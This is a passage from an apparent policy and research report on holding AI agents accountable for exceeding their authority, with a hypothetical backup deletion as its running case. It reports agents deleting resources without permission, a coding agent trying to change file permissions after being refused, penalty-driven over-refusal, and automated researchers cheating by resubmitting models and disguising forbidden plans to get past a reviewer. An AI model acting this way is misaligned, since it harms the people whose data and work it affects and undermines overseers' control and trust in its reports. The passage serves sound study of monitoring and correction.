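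The bill is still a proposal. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the legislation, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it and the CLAIM Act among measures that might shape the next Congress's agenda. The CLAIM Act, a House proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

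If the bill has not passed by January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. The Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That may help the bill, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and the Democrats alone would not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

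### Sanctions on an agent's standing

A deployer can restrict its own agent without needing a statute. It can revoke the agent's credentials or narrow its permissions within minutes, as companies routinely do with human employees' accounts. Other sanctions affect what the agent can do in future dealings. The agent may lose work because of a bad record, its supplier may forfeit a deposit, or an insurer may charge more to cover it. These three sanctions are still largely proposals for AI agents.

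All of these sanctions change the agent's standing, but a person or company bears any financial loss. If the sub-agent gets less work, its supplier earns less, so the sanctions can deter the supplier even if they don't deter the agent.

A deposit partly solves the problem of defendants who cannot pay, because the money is set aside before anything goes wrong. If the sub-agent's supplier had deposited $20,000 before the overnight job, the firm could have recovered that much even if the supplier was insolvent. A neutral third party should hold the deposit and decide when the supplier forfeits it, because the firm's own label is part of the dispute.

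### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, set out precise rules for widening and narrowing an agent's permissions. They start from the problem that an agent may change after somebody has authorised it. It can store new memories, acquire a tool or run on an updated model while keeping permissions that the user gave to an earlier version. Their scheme works as follows:

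1. The user fixes a ceiling B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under this grant of authority. The user also sets a smaller starting authority P₀ and lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive.
2. During the job, the system can propose a new set of permissions. It may always remove permissions, but it may add them only if it has the evidence specified in the grant, such as a record of passed tests.
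3. A monitor that the agent cannot alter removes anything above the ceiling. In symbols, P = P_proposed ∩ B.
4. If the agent or its task changes in a way that is not on the user's list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling.

In the backup case, the ceiling could be reading the storage area and deleting the five named environments. The sub-agent might start with permission only to read, and get permission to delete the five once it had produced a correct list. If it also proposed to delete "test-old", the monitor would remove that item because it is not in B. If the supplier replaced the underlying model at midnight and the firm had not allowed for that, the job would stop until the firm renewed the grant.

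A change of task can matter as much as a change in the agent. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a coding agent moves from testing software to releasing it. The model and tools stay the same, but the next action has much more serious consequences, so a grant of authority can require new approval at that point.

Because narrowing an agent's permissions requires no evidence, the firm could restrict both agents the morning it discovered the loss, investigate, and then restore the permissions of whichever agent had behaved properly. A mistaken restriction would mean some lost work, but it would be much easier to undo than a mistaken award of damages. Narrowing is therefore a good interim measure while attribution is uncertain, although it would be a poor way to compensate anyone.

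An agent's good record can never raise the ceiling on its authority because, as Zhang and Zhang argue, the agent often produces the tests and histories that would justify giving it more. A manipulated agent could pass easy tests to gain access to something valuable. An agent's record may therefore determine how much authority it can use within that ceiling, but only the user can issue a higher one. Tighter security requires evidence from outside the session, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh approval.

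One proof shows that no change in the agent can raise its protected effects above the ceilings that users set. It assumes that the monitor checks every protected effect, that a request never understates what an action will do, that no sub-agent receives authority beyond a user's ceiling, and that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. A deletion tool that quietly removed linked backups would violate the second assumption.

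The proof also does not show that an action served the user's purpose, because a user can set the ceiling too high, just as a principal can issue too broad a credential. Zhang and Zhang contribute a formal model, a proof and a classification of changes meant to make the problem testable. It is still not known how often working agents would stop unnecessarily, or how much of this users would tolerate.

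### Judging the choice of sub-agent

Narrowing the sub-agent's permissions does not affect an orchestrator that keeps choosing unsuitable sub-agents. To sanction a bad choice, a forum needs a record, made at the time of delegation, of which sub-agents were available, what information the orchestrator had about each, which one it chose, and what instructions and permissions it passed on. A later entry would record the result.

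Suppose the orchestrator could have used a sub-agent that always checked contents, but chose a cheaper one with two mistaken deletions on its record. The loss would count against the orchestrator's record as well as the sub-agent's. If both candidates had clean records, the choice was reasonable and the loss should not count against the orchestrator. A score based only on results would not reflect this difference and might push orchestrators to avoid difficult jobs.

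The record would also show that the rule was dropped, because it includes the instructions. As with the message logs, someone other than the orchestrator's supplier should hold a copy.

### Pricing an action

Actuarial pricing charges for an action according to the loss it is likely to cause. In its simplest form,

price = probability of a loss × size of the loss + the insurer's costs.

Suppose an insurer has records of 2,000 unchecked deletions like the sub-agent's, two of which each caused a $90,000 loss. Leaving out its own costs, the insurer should charge $90 for each unchecked deletion. If checking the contents costs $1 and prevents nearly all such losses, a supplier that pays these charges has a clear reason to make its agent check.

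After the firm's loss, the records show three losses in 2,001 deletions, so the charge rises to about $135. The increase works as a sanction even if the insurer doesn't intend to punish anyone. But it depends on how investigators attribute the loss. If they attributed all of it to the firm's label, the charge for unchecked deletions would stay at $90 and the sub-agent's supplier would have less reason to change anything.

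These prices are unreliable because losses are so rare that a single event raised the charge by half. Benchmarks such as AuthorizationBench cannot supply the missing data, because they do not measure how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work or how much money is lost when they do. A new model has no loss history, and an updated model's history may be a poor guide to its future losses. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, but thousands of companies may run the same model, and one flaw could cause claims from all of them at once.

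A deeper objection to charging for actions that the principal has forbidden is that a system that weighs costs may treat the charge as the price of permission, which the principal never offered to sell. For example, it may delete a customer's records and accept the $500 charge for doing so. Pricing therefore suits risky actions within the authorised scope, while forbidden actions need a limit that no payment can raise.

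### Can an AI be punished?

So far, people and companies have borne every sanction. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that sanctioning an agent directly may sometimes be useful. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately as needed, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

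Their main precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can cause great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can "arrest" the ship itself without assuming that it is guilty. If nobody appears to defend it and satisfy the claim, a court can order its sale to pay the judgment.

Leibo and colleagues apply this to an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm years later, there may be no responsible person to sue. A court could instead seize the agent's operating funds or order the "arrest" of its core software. This requires the agent to have what they call an address, a stable identity through which others can find it and impose consequences. Registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identifier could provide one.

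The argument is convincing for seizing money, because a victim can use an agent's money just as well as a person's. It is much weaker for deterrence. Arresting a ship pressures an owner who wants it back, but an ownerless agent has no such person to pressure, and a language model may have nothing it wants to keep. The model may write that it fears shutdown even if no such fear affects its choices. Designing an agent to value its own funds would create the conflicts of interest that Kolt warns about.

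Copying also makes sanctions harder to apply, because anyone with a model's files can start another copy in minutes, whereas a ship in port is a single valuable object. Suppose a bad record would cost the sub-agent's supplier $5,000 in lost business, but registering the same software under a new name costs $50. The supplier will prefer the new name, so the sanction will cost it only $50.

Making every newcomer start with few permissions would remove much of this advantage, because the renamed agent would have to earn its authority again. Requiring a deposit for each new identity would also help, but both measures burden honest newcomers. Tying the record to the model's fingerprint burdens them less but is easy to evade, since slight retraining changes the fingerprint. Tying it to the supplier is harder to evade, although a determined supplier could set up another company.

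The opposite mistake is to punish too many copies of the model. The model behind the sub-agent may also run agents for thousands of other customers, with different instructions and tools. Shutting down all these agents because of the firm's loss would penalise customers whose agents had done nothing wrong. Only a serious fault in the model itself would justify that.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, is mainly about cases where an AI causes a harm that would be a crime if a person had done it, but no identifiable person is criminally responsible. Abbott and Sarch argue that there is a coherent case for punishing an AI even though it has no guilty mind in the ordinary sense, because the law already convicts corporations and sometimes punishes without proof of intent. Convicting an AI could express condemnation of the harm and deter developers and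 owners who stand to lose a valuable system.

They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified. It would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks. Modest changes to criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the problem better. The deterrence they identify also works through developers and owners, which is a good reason to sanction those people directly whenever a court can find them.

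Punishing software could even protect its owners. If the law treated the sub-agent as a separate defendant with $10,000 in its own account, and the supplier owed nothing beyond that, the supplier could keep its profits elsewhere and give each agent only a small balance. The maritime precedent has a similar weakness. American law often allows a shipowner who did not know of the fault to limit liability to the value of the ship after the accident, which may be almost nothing if the ship sank.

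A legislature could avoid this by letting victims collect from an agent's funds while keeping its owner liable for the rest. If the orchestrator's supplier owed the firm $75,000 and a court seized $10,000 from an agent the supplier owned, the supplier would still owe $65,000. If an agent had no owner, the victim would recover only what was in the agent's account, unless the law had required somebody to buy insurance before the agent started running.

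## Changing the agent's behaviour after an attributed excess

Paying for the lost backup does not stop the sub-agent from deleting another one. The three faults behind the deletion also have to be fixed, and each needs a change in a different place. The firm can correct the wrong label (A) without changing any agent. Fixing the dropped rule (B) means changing how the orchestrator writes its messages, and fixing the missing check (C) means changing the sub-agent or its deletion tool.

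A reliable check prevents the loss by itself, because the firm loses the backup only when C and either A or B hold. Relabelling the backup or restoring the rule alone does not, because the other fault remains. If an attribution method identified only the orchestrator's fault, the deployer might add the missing rule and still lose the next mislabelled backup. Qi and colleagues find that most multi-agent systems have no way to turn even a correct diagnosis into a change in how their agents work together.

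Corrections to an agent differ in depth. The shallowest restrict its permissions and tools, deeper ones change its instructions and memory, and the deepest change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Retraining takes much longer than changing permissions, can alter unrelated behaviour, and may affect every customer who uses the model.

### Permissions and tools

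A control on an agent's tools works whatever the model decides to do. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a wrapper, a piece of software that intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks for three problems:

- *Missing information.* The call must contain every field that the tool requires.
- *Unverified state.* The wrapper queries the system up to five times to confirm what the agent has assumed.
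- *Missing authority.* Before a binding action, a separate language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user approved it. This model cannot see the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for one manipulation to fool both.

When a check fails, the wrapper blocks the call and reports the missing condition. The agent can then ask the user, make one limited check, or hand the task to a person.

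The researchers ran seven models through 120 simulated scenarios in which the agent lacked something it needed, and 24 matching scenarios in which the user had supplied it. They compared the wrapper with a written instruction to pause and with no policy. The table shows results for four of the models, in percentages.

| Model | Unsafe actions blocked: no policy | Instruction | Wrapper | Authorised tasks completed: no policy | Instruction | Wrapper |
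|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 4.2 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 75.8 | 90.0 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 63.3 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini followed the same instruction without this problem, so a deployer cannot predict the effect of such a rule on a model without testing it.

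The wrapper blocked the most unsafe actions for all seven models, although Llama completed four fewer authorised tasks with it than with no policy. These results are preliminary because each authorised task accounts for about four percentage points, all 144 scenarios derive from 24 originals, and the researchers built them around the same three problems the wrapper checks for. The experiment shows that an external check can work, but it provides much weaker evidence about how often one would interrupt ordinary work.

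A wrapper's decisions also depend on what it reads. If the orchestrator had told the sub-agent to clear everything marked "test", the separate model might have treated that as approval to delete "test-old". Someone also has to write a policy for each tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a small, fixed set of tools but a serious burden for a company with hundreds.

### Instructions and memory

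Changing an agent's instructions takes little effort, and small differences in what they require can have large effects. In OverAct, the benchmark of unneeded tool calls, Zhang and colleagues put a list of permitted tools in the prompt. When the list contained exactly the tools that the request needed, agents called 0.96 times the minimum number and still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the list included extra tools, agents used them roughly in proportion to their number. A precise list works well, but someone has to know in advance which tools the task requires.

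Zhang and colleagues also tried SelfAudit, a method that does not need such a list. The agent plans its tool calls, justifies each one from the user's words, and removes those it cannot justify. The researchers tested the two steps separately and together on requests of moderate or low precision. They measured excess by the kinds of personal information that the extra calls exposed.

| Method | Change in privacy-related excess | Needed tools called |
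|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 94% |
| Justify each call | +9% | 96% |
| Remove unneeded calls | −36% | 91% |
| Justify, then remove | −43% | 89% |

Only asking the agent for justifications made the excess worse. A deployer might well respond to an incident by making the agent explain itself before acting, but this result suggests that this does little good unless the agent must also drop whatever it cannot justify.

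Instructions for correcting an agent can come from past incidents. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that learns conditional rules for coding agents from records of runs that went wrong. The rules reduced the share of abnormal runs from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised successful completion from 21.7% to 35.0%. "Abnormal" covers damage to the code, skipped tests and unsupported reports as well as actions outside the task, so the drop does not show how much unauthorised activity the rules prevented. The main drawback was the refusal of legitimate work. *HPFA* (2026) describes a related system, AgentDebug, which diagnoses a complete failed run and produces corrective feedback from it.

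Lessons stored in an agent's memory need to be at the right level of generality. "Never delete test-old" protects only one resource, while "never delete anything without asking" would halt the overnight job. "Open a resource before deleting it" addresses fault C. The deployer also has to give the lesson to every copy of the sub-agent, since a new copy does not automatically share the old one's memory. If the attribution was wrong, this spreads the mistake to every copy.

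### Penalties in training

Instructions and wrappers do not change the model's underlying tendencies. Much of an agent's tendency to overstep may come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that training agents to complete tasks makes them persist after their attempts have stopped achieving anything. In one of its examples, a coding agent tries to edit a file and is refused, checks who owns the file, then tries to change the permissions and is refused again. Within five steps it has enough evidence that only someone with higher privileges can help, but current agents tend to treat such an obstacle as a problem to solve.

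*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested the effect of training on tasks that agents could finish without breaking any requirement. Training on task reward alone made existing violations more common and produced new ones. Measuring useful work more accurately would not necessarily help, because an agent that exceeds its allowance of service calls may do more useful work.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

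R′ = R − λE,

where R is the reward for the task, E is the measured excess, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose E is 1 if a monitor detects an excess in the run and 0 otherwise. Skipping the check saves time and so earns the sub-agent an extra 0.1 in reward. It causes an excess in 2% of runs, and the monitor detects half of those. The expected penalty for skipping is then

λ × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01λ,

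so the penalty must exceed 10 before checking becomes the better choice. The logic is the same as in Polinsky and Shavell's rule for damages.

Monitors also raise false alarms. If the monitor wrongly reports an excess in 1% of careful runs, a penalty of 10 lowers the average reward for a careful run by 0.1. False alarms also occur in careless runs, so the incentive to check rather than skip stays about the same. But an agent can avoid the penalty by refusing the task. If finishing earns 1 and refusing earns 0, refusing is better whenever the agent has less than a 10% chance of finishing.

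The problem gets worse as the excess gets rarer, as the table shows.

| What the monitor penalises | Unchecked runs in which it occurs | Share detected | Penalty must exceed | Cost of 1% false alarms to a careful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An excess | 2% | 50% | 10 | 0.1 |
| An excess, with perfect detection | 2% | 100% | 5 | 0.05 |
| A rarer excess | 0.2% | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| The missing check itself | 100% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.002 |

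When the excess is rarer, penalties from false alarms cancel the whole reward for finishing, and the agent does best by refusing everything. Penalising the missing check avoids this because every careless run skips the check, not just the few that end badly. The developer then needs a clear rule requiring the check and a log that records reads as well as deletions.

OverAct counted some calls as excess that annotators would have welcomed, so training an agent on its score would penalise some behaviour that users want.

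### Constraints with an adjustable multiplier

Choosing λ by hand is difficult because the developer rarely knows how often skipping a check pays off or how often a monitor misses an excess. A constraint lets the developer choose a tolerated level of excess, b, and leaves the size of the penalty to the training process. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the standard form, which in this notation is to find

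max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of the expected value of R − λ(E − b).

In practice, the training program adjusts λ as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured excess − b)).

If the tolerated rate is 1%, the measured rate is 3% and the step size is 50, λ rises by 1. Once the rate drops below 1%, λ starts to fall and the agent can again put more weight on its task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such systems usually learn separate estimates of future reward and future cost, so the program can calculate whether an action has a higher cost than expected in a given situation.

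*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to language models, maximising helpfulness while keeping expected harm under a threshold. Papers disagree on whether the approach is better than a fixed penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), a robotics paper, objects that under a fixed penalty, a run that breaks the limit can still be attractive if its reward is high enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that an adjustable multiplier does not guarantee both safety and good performance, and returns to a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the threshold.

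Both approaches control an average. An agent could meet a 1% limit by behaving perfectly with test environments and carelessly with backups. At 10,000 jobs a night, the limit would still allow 100 excesses. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents trained with a multiplier are usually too cautious in safe situations and still unsafe in hazardous ones. A separate limit for each kind of situation would help, but for irreversible actions a deployer still needs a control outside the model.

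These studies concern harmful text or the physical safety of robots. They show how to train under a limit, but anyone applying these methods to authority would first need a reliable measure of excess that training could limit.

### Impact penalties

Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to penalise side effects without listing them in advance. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Roughly, the penalty is the average, over all states s, of

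max(0, ease of reaching s from the baseline − ease of reaching s from the current state).

The agent receives a small penalty for moving a vase, because it can move the vase back, but a large one for breaking it, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. The goals can be random. The penalty for action a in situation s is proportional to

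Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue goal i afterwards. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages an agent from acquiring abilities that its task does not require.

Both methods depend on a baseline, and a poor choice can encourage unwanted behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to undo other people's changes. An agent may undo its own work if the baseline is a world in which it never acted. For example, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Researchers dealt with this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same step.

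The early tests used small grid worlds. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a much larger and more complex game, and reduced side effects while keeping task performance competitive. That year Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for preserving their ability to carry out possible future tasks.

An impact penalty measures lost or changed options, which is a poor measure of whether an agent exceeded its authority. It would penalise the sub-agent for deleting the five test environments as well as the backup, although the firm had asked for the test environments to be deleted. Archiving Emily's emails would incur almost no penalty because she can restore them, and reading private data might incur none. Nor can anyone list every reachable state of a company's computer systems. Benchmarks for language-model agents mostly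 compare actions with an authorised scope instead. The older idea of an impact penalty may still help identify actions that are hard to reverse and so need approval.

### Credit assignment

A penalty at the end of a run does not show which action caused it. If the run has 40 steps, a simple training method makes all 40 less likely, even though 39 may have been harmless. The effect on harmless steps averages out over enough runs, but an excess that occurs in 2% of runs provides few examples. Deciding how much each step contributed to the final reward is called credit assignment.

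*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) describes agents that choose the right tools but write a poor final answer, so training penalises the correct tool calls along with the answer. Training the planning stage separately, with a reward for calling a complete set of tools, improved planning by 8% to 12%. But this reward does not discourage unnecessary tool calls, so it could lead agents to exceed their authority more often.

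With step-level attribution, training can penalise a particular action. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) describes ELPO, a method that restarts runs from intermediate points and uses a binary search to find the first step after which the task can no longer succeed. Training then concentrates on that step, which is the decisive error under the inevitability definition. In the backup case, this is the unchecked deletion. Targeting the deletion is right for correcting the sub-agent, but it does not correct the orchestrator's message.

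The step ELPO chooses can change with the current model and the number of continuations sampled. The method also assumes a single critical step and may miss errors that interact, as the three faults did.

Other methods need less certainty about where the error lies. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole run with credit for each step, weighting the two by how improbable the model's response was at that step. On two benchmarks, text-based household tasks and simulated online shopping, its method had the highest average success rate of those compared.

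Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive a score for each step from two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after:

A(s, a) = β log [π_after(a | s) / π_before(a | s)].

Here π is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s, and β is a constant from training. The score is high if reinforcement learning made the action more likely. It needs no human labels, whereas the usual ways of scoring steps require expensive annotation or many repeated attempts, and nobody can repeat an attempt after an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. With this score, Oh and colleagues located errors almost as accurately as a method trained specifically to do so. They used the score to evaluate finished runs, not to retrain the agent.

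The score reflects whatever training rewarded, so if training rewarded only completion, an unauthorised shortcut may score well. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) makes the related point that step-level methods in general mainly redistribute a reward that comes from elsewhere. Better credit assignment therefore cannot add information about authority that the reward lacks.

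Assigning credit is harder in longer runs and larger teams. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated credit-assignment methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Existing methods for teams give credit for actions but not for messages between agents, so they would miss the rule that the orchestrator left out of its message. The best attribution methods find the labelled step in about half of short logs, and penalising the wrong step might teach the sub-agent to stop listing resources before it deletes them.

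The experiments with these training methods measured task success or planning quality, not whether agents stayed within their authority. They support the idea that more precise credit improves learning, but we don't yet know whether it reduces excess.

### When to ask first

An agent can avoid many excesses by asking the principal before it acts. In simple terms, it should ask when

probability of loss × size of loss > cost of asking.

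If there is a 2% chance that "test-old" holds something worth $90,000, the expected loss from deleting it is $1,800. Interrupting someone at a cost of $5 is clearly worthwhile, and would be even if the chance were one in 17,000. If a routine deletion has a one in 100,000 chance of the same loss, the expected loss is 90 cents, so the agent should go ahead.

This assumes that asking would prevent the loss. If the principal would catch the mistake only one time in ten, the question is worth $180, and if the principal approves everything without reading, it is worth nothing. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about agents that pay for advice from a language model. The agent should ask only if the answer could change what it does. Uncertainty alone does not justify a request, because every plausible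 view of the situation may lead to the same action. The sub-agent should also use any cheaper source of information before asking the principal, such as opening the resource if that costs $1.

Agents can learn when to act and when to ask the user from experiments on their own behaviour. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests each permitted action, such as calling a tool or asking the user, from a saved point in a task and records whether the task succeeds, how much interaction it takes, and whether a critical error occurs. A separate controller learns from these results to predict the value of each action and picks the best one. Ordinary records of past runs cannot teach this directly because they do not show what would have happened if an agent that went ahead had asked instead. Someone still has to decide how many extra questions are acceptable to prevent one critical error.

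The threshold is also incomplete as a rule about authority. An agent weighing expected loss would never have asked Emily about her promotional emails, although the decision was hers. If the principal has reserved a decision, the agent should ask, however small the sum at stake. Weighing expected loss is better suited to cases where the scope of the agent's authority is unclear.

### How corrections fail

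Over-caution is the most common problem in these experiments, and penalties can cause it as easily as instructions can. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a text-generating model that was penalised for repetition, lack of variety and other faults. Together these penalties outweighed the reward for good writing, and the model learned to echo its prompt as the safest option. The researchers concluded that developers must set penalties in proportion to rewards. A penalty of 10 for an excess on a task worth 1 would be disproportionate, which is another reason to attach a small penalty to the missing check.

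A correction may be too narrow. A sub-agent trained on a case in which it deleted a backup might check anything that looks like a backup and still delete an unlabelled archive. Unwanted lessons, however, can spread beyond the behaviour that was trained. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that models which learn to exploit flaws in their rewards may go on to more serious misconduct, including sabotage. Penalties can also teach an agent to hide an excess instead of avoiding it, so developers should keep some checks out of training.

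Replaying the original incident is too weak a test of a correction. A deployer should also try the agent on unfamiliar cases, some where it should stop and some where it has permission to continue. An agent that refuses every deletion, for example, would pass the first group but fail the second.

### The automated-researchers study

Designing and testing corrections takes skilled people a long time, and developers have begun to automate the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce specific safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had the job of retraining other models to remove ten kinds of unwanted behaviour.

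The ten were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to injected instructions, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The score for each benchmark was

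(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and the evaluator combined the three to five benchmarks for a failure using a geometric mean. A method that left any one of them unimproved therefore scored zero overall. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

For each failure, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them did better than untrained models in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

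The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so luck inflated their score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. An agent still costs far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

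In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues had the agent work on all ten failures at once because fixing one can make another worse. A deployer who retrains an agent after a single incident runs the same risk.

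Some automated researchers broke the rules themselves. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

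The study does not cover agents that exceed their authority. The closest failures it covers are power seeking and privacy violations, but an agent can delete a backup without permission while neither seeking power nor revealing anything. The main experiments used small models, with about two to seven billion parameters, and did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for agents because further training to complete tasks could bring the old behaviour back. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*; the current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

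*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that where success is hard to judge, optimisation favours the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and that automated researchers with the same training may all make the same ones. Some excesses are easy to detect, since a program can count deletions outside a written list of permitted ones. Others are harder, because whether a reasonable user would have allowed a particular action is often a matter of judgment.

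Developers could still try the method on excess if they had enough good tests. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so optimising for OverAct or AuthorizationBench alone would probably not be enough. The automated researchers would need several measures of excess, a further measure that they never see, and a set of authorised tasks to detect methods that succeed by making the agent refuse.

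## Investigating incidents for both blame and learning

The people who know most about an agent's failure often have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer at the orchestrator's supplier had known for months that the orchestrator sometimes left out rules when it delegated tasks. If she says so after the backup is lost, the supplier can fix the fault and warn its other customers. But lawyers for the firm that lost the backup can use her statement to argue that the loss was foreseeable, so her employer may prefer her to say nothing.

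Blame and learning also require different evidence. An order to pay $15,000 requires proof against a particular company, which must have a chance to answer it. Much weaker evidence can justify a correction. Even if there is only a 30% chance that the dropped rule contributed to the loss, the supplier should add the rule to every delegation, because doing so takes almost no effort. Anyone trying to learn would also want to know about the nights when the sub-agent nearly deleted a backup and somebody stopped it, which no court will examine because nobody lost anything.

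### How aviation separates them

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then created a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were unlikely to confide in the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over licences, has run the programme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

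A pilot who reports a violation within ten days also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself as evidence against the pilot, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

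The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes and cannot punish anyone. Federal law keeps the board's accident reports, including its conclusions about probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports, which contain information such as instrument readings. Victims can sue, but they have to prove the cause with their own experts.

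### Immunity and just culture

One objection to immunity is that it protects negligent people who know to file a report. Two pilots may make the same careless mistake, and only the one who fails to report it risks losing a licence. The objection is stronger for AI because the reporting party would usually be a company, whose lawyers could routinely file a report after every incident.

Safety specialists usually reply with the idea of a "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s and EU aviation law has since adopted. In a just culture, people are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations, but not for honest mistakes. Reason suggested asking whether somebody else with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual does little good, because the next person will probably make the same mistake.

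Suppose an engineer left the sub-agent's confirmation step off because the installation guide told her to. Most engineers would have done the same, so the guide needs changing. An engineer who switched the step off after two warnings about mistaken deletions has a much weaker excuse.

This reply depends on trusting whoever decides which mistakes were honest. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, points out that conduct everyone treated as normal before a disaster can look reckless afterward. The American reporting system reduces this problem by setting most of its conditions in advance.

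Aviation's immunity is also narrower than the objection suggests, because it protects a pilot from the regulator but not an airline from injured passengers. A similar rule for AI could shield a developer's employees from punishment for what they report while still requiring the developer to compensate the firm for its loss. The developer would still have a financial reason to discourage its employees from reporting.

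### What AI developers must report

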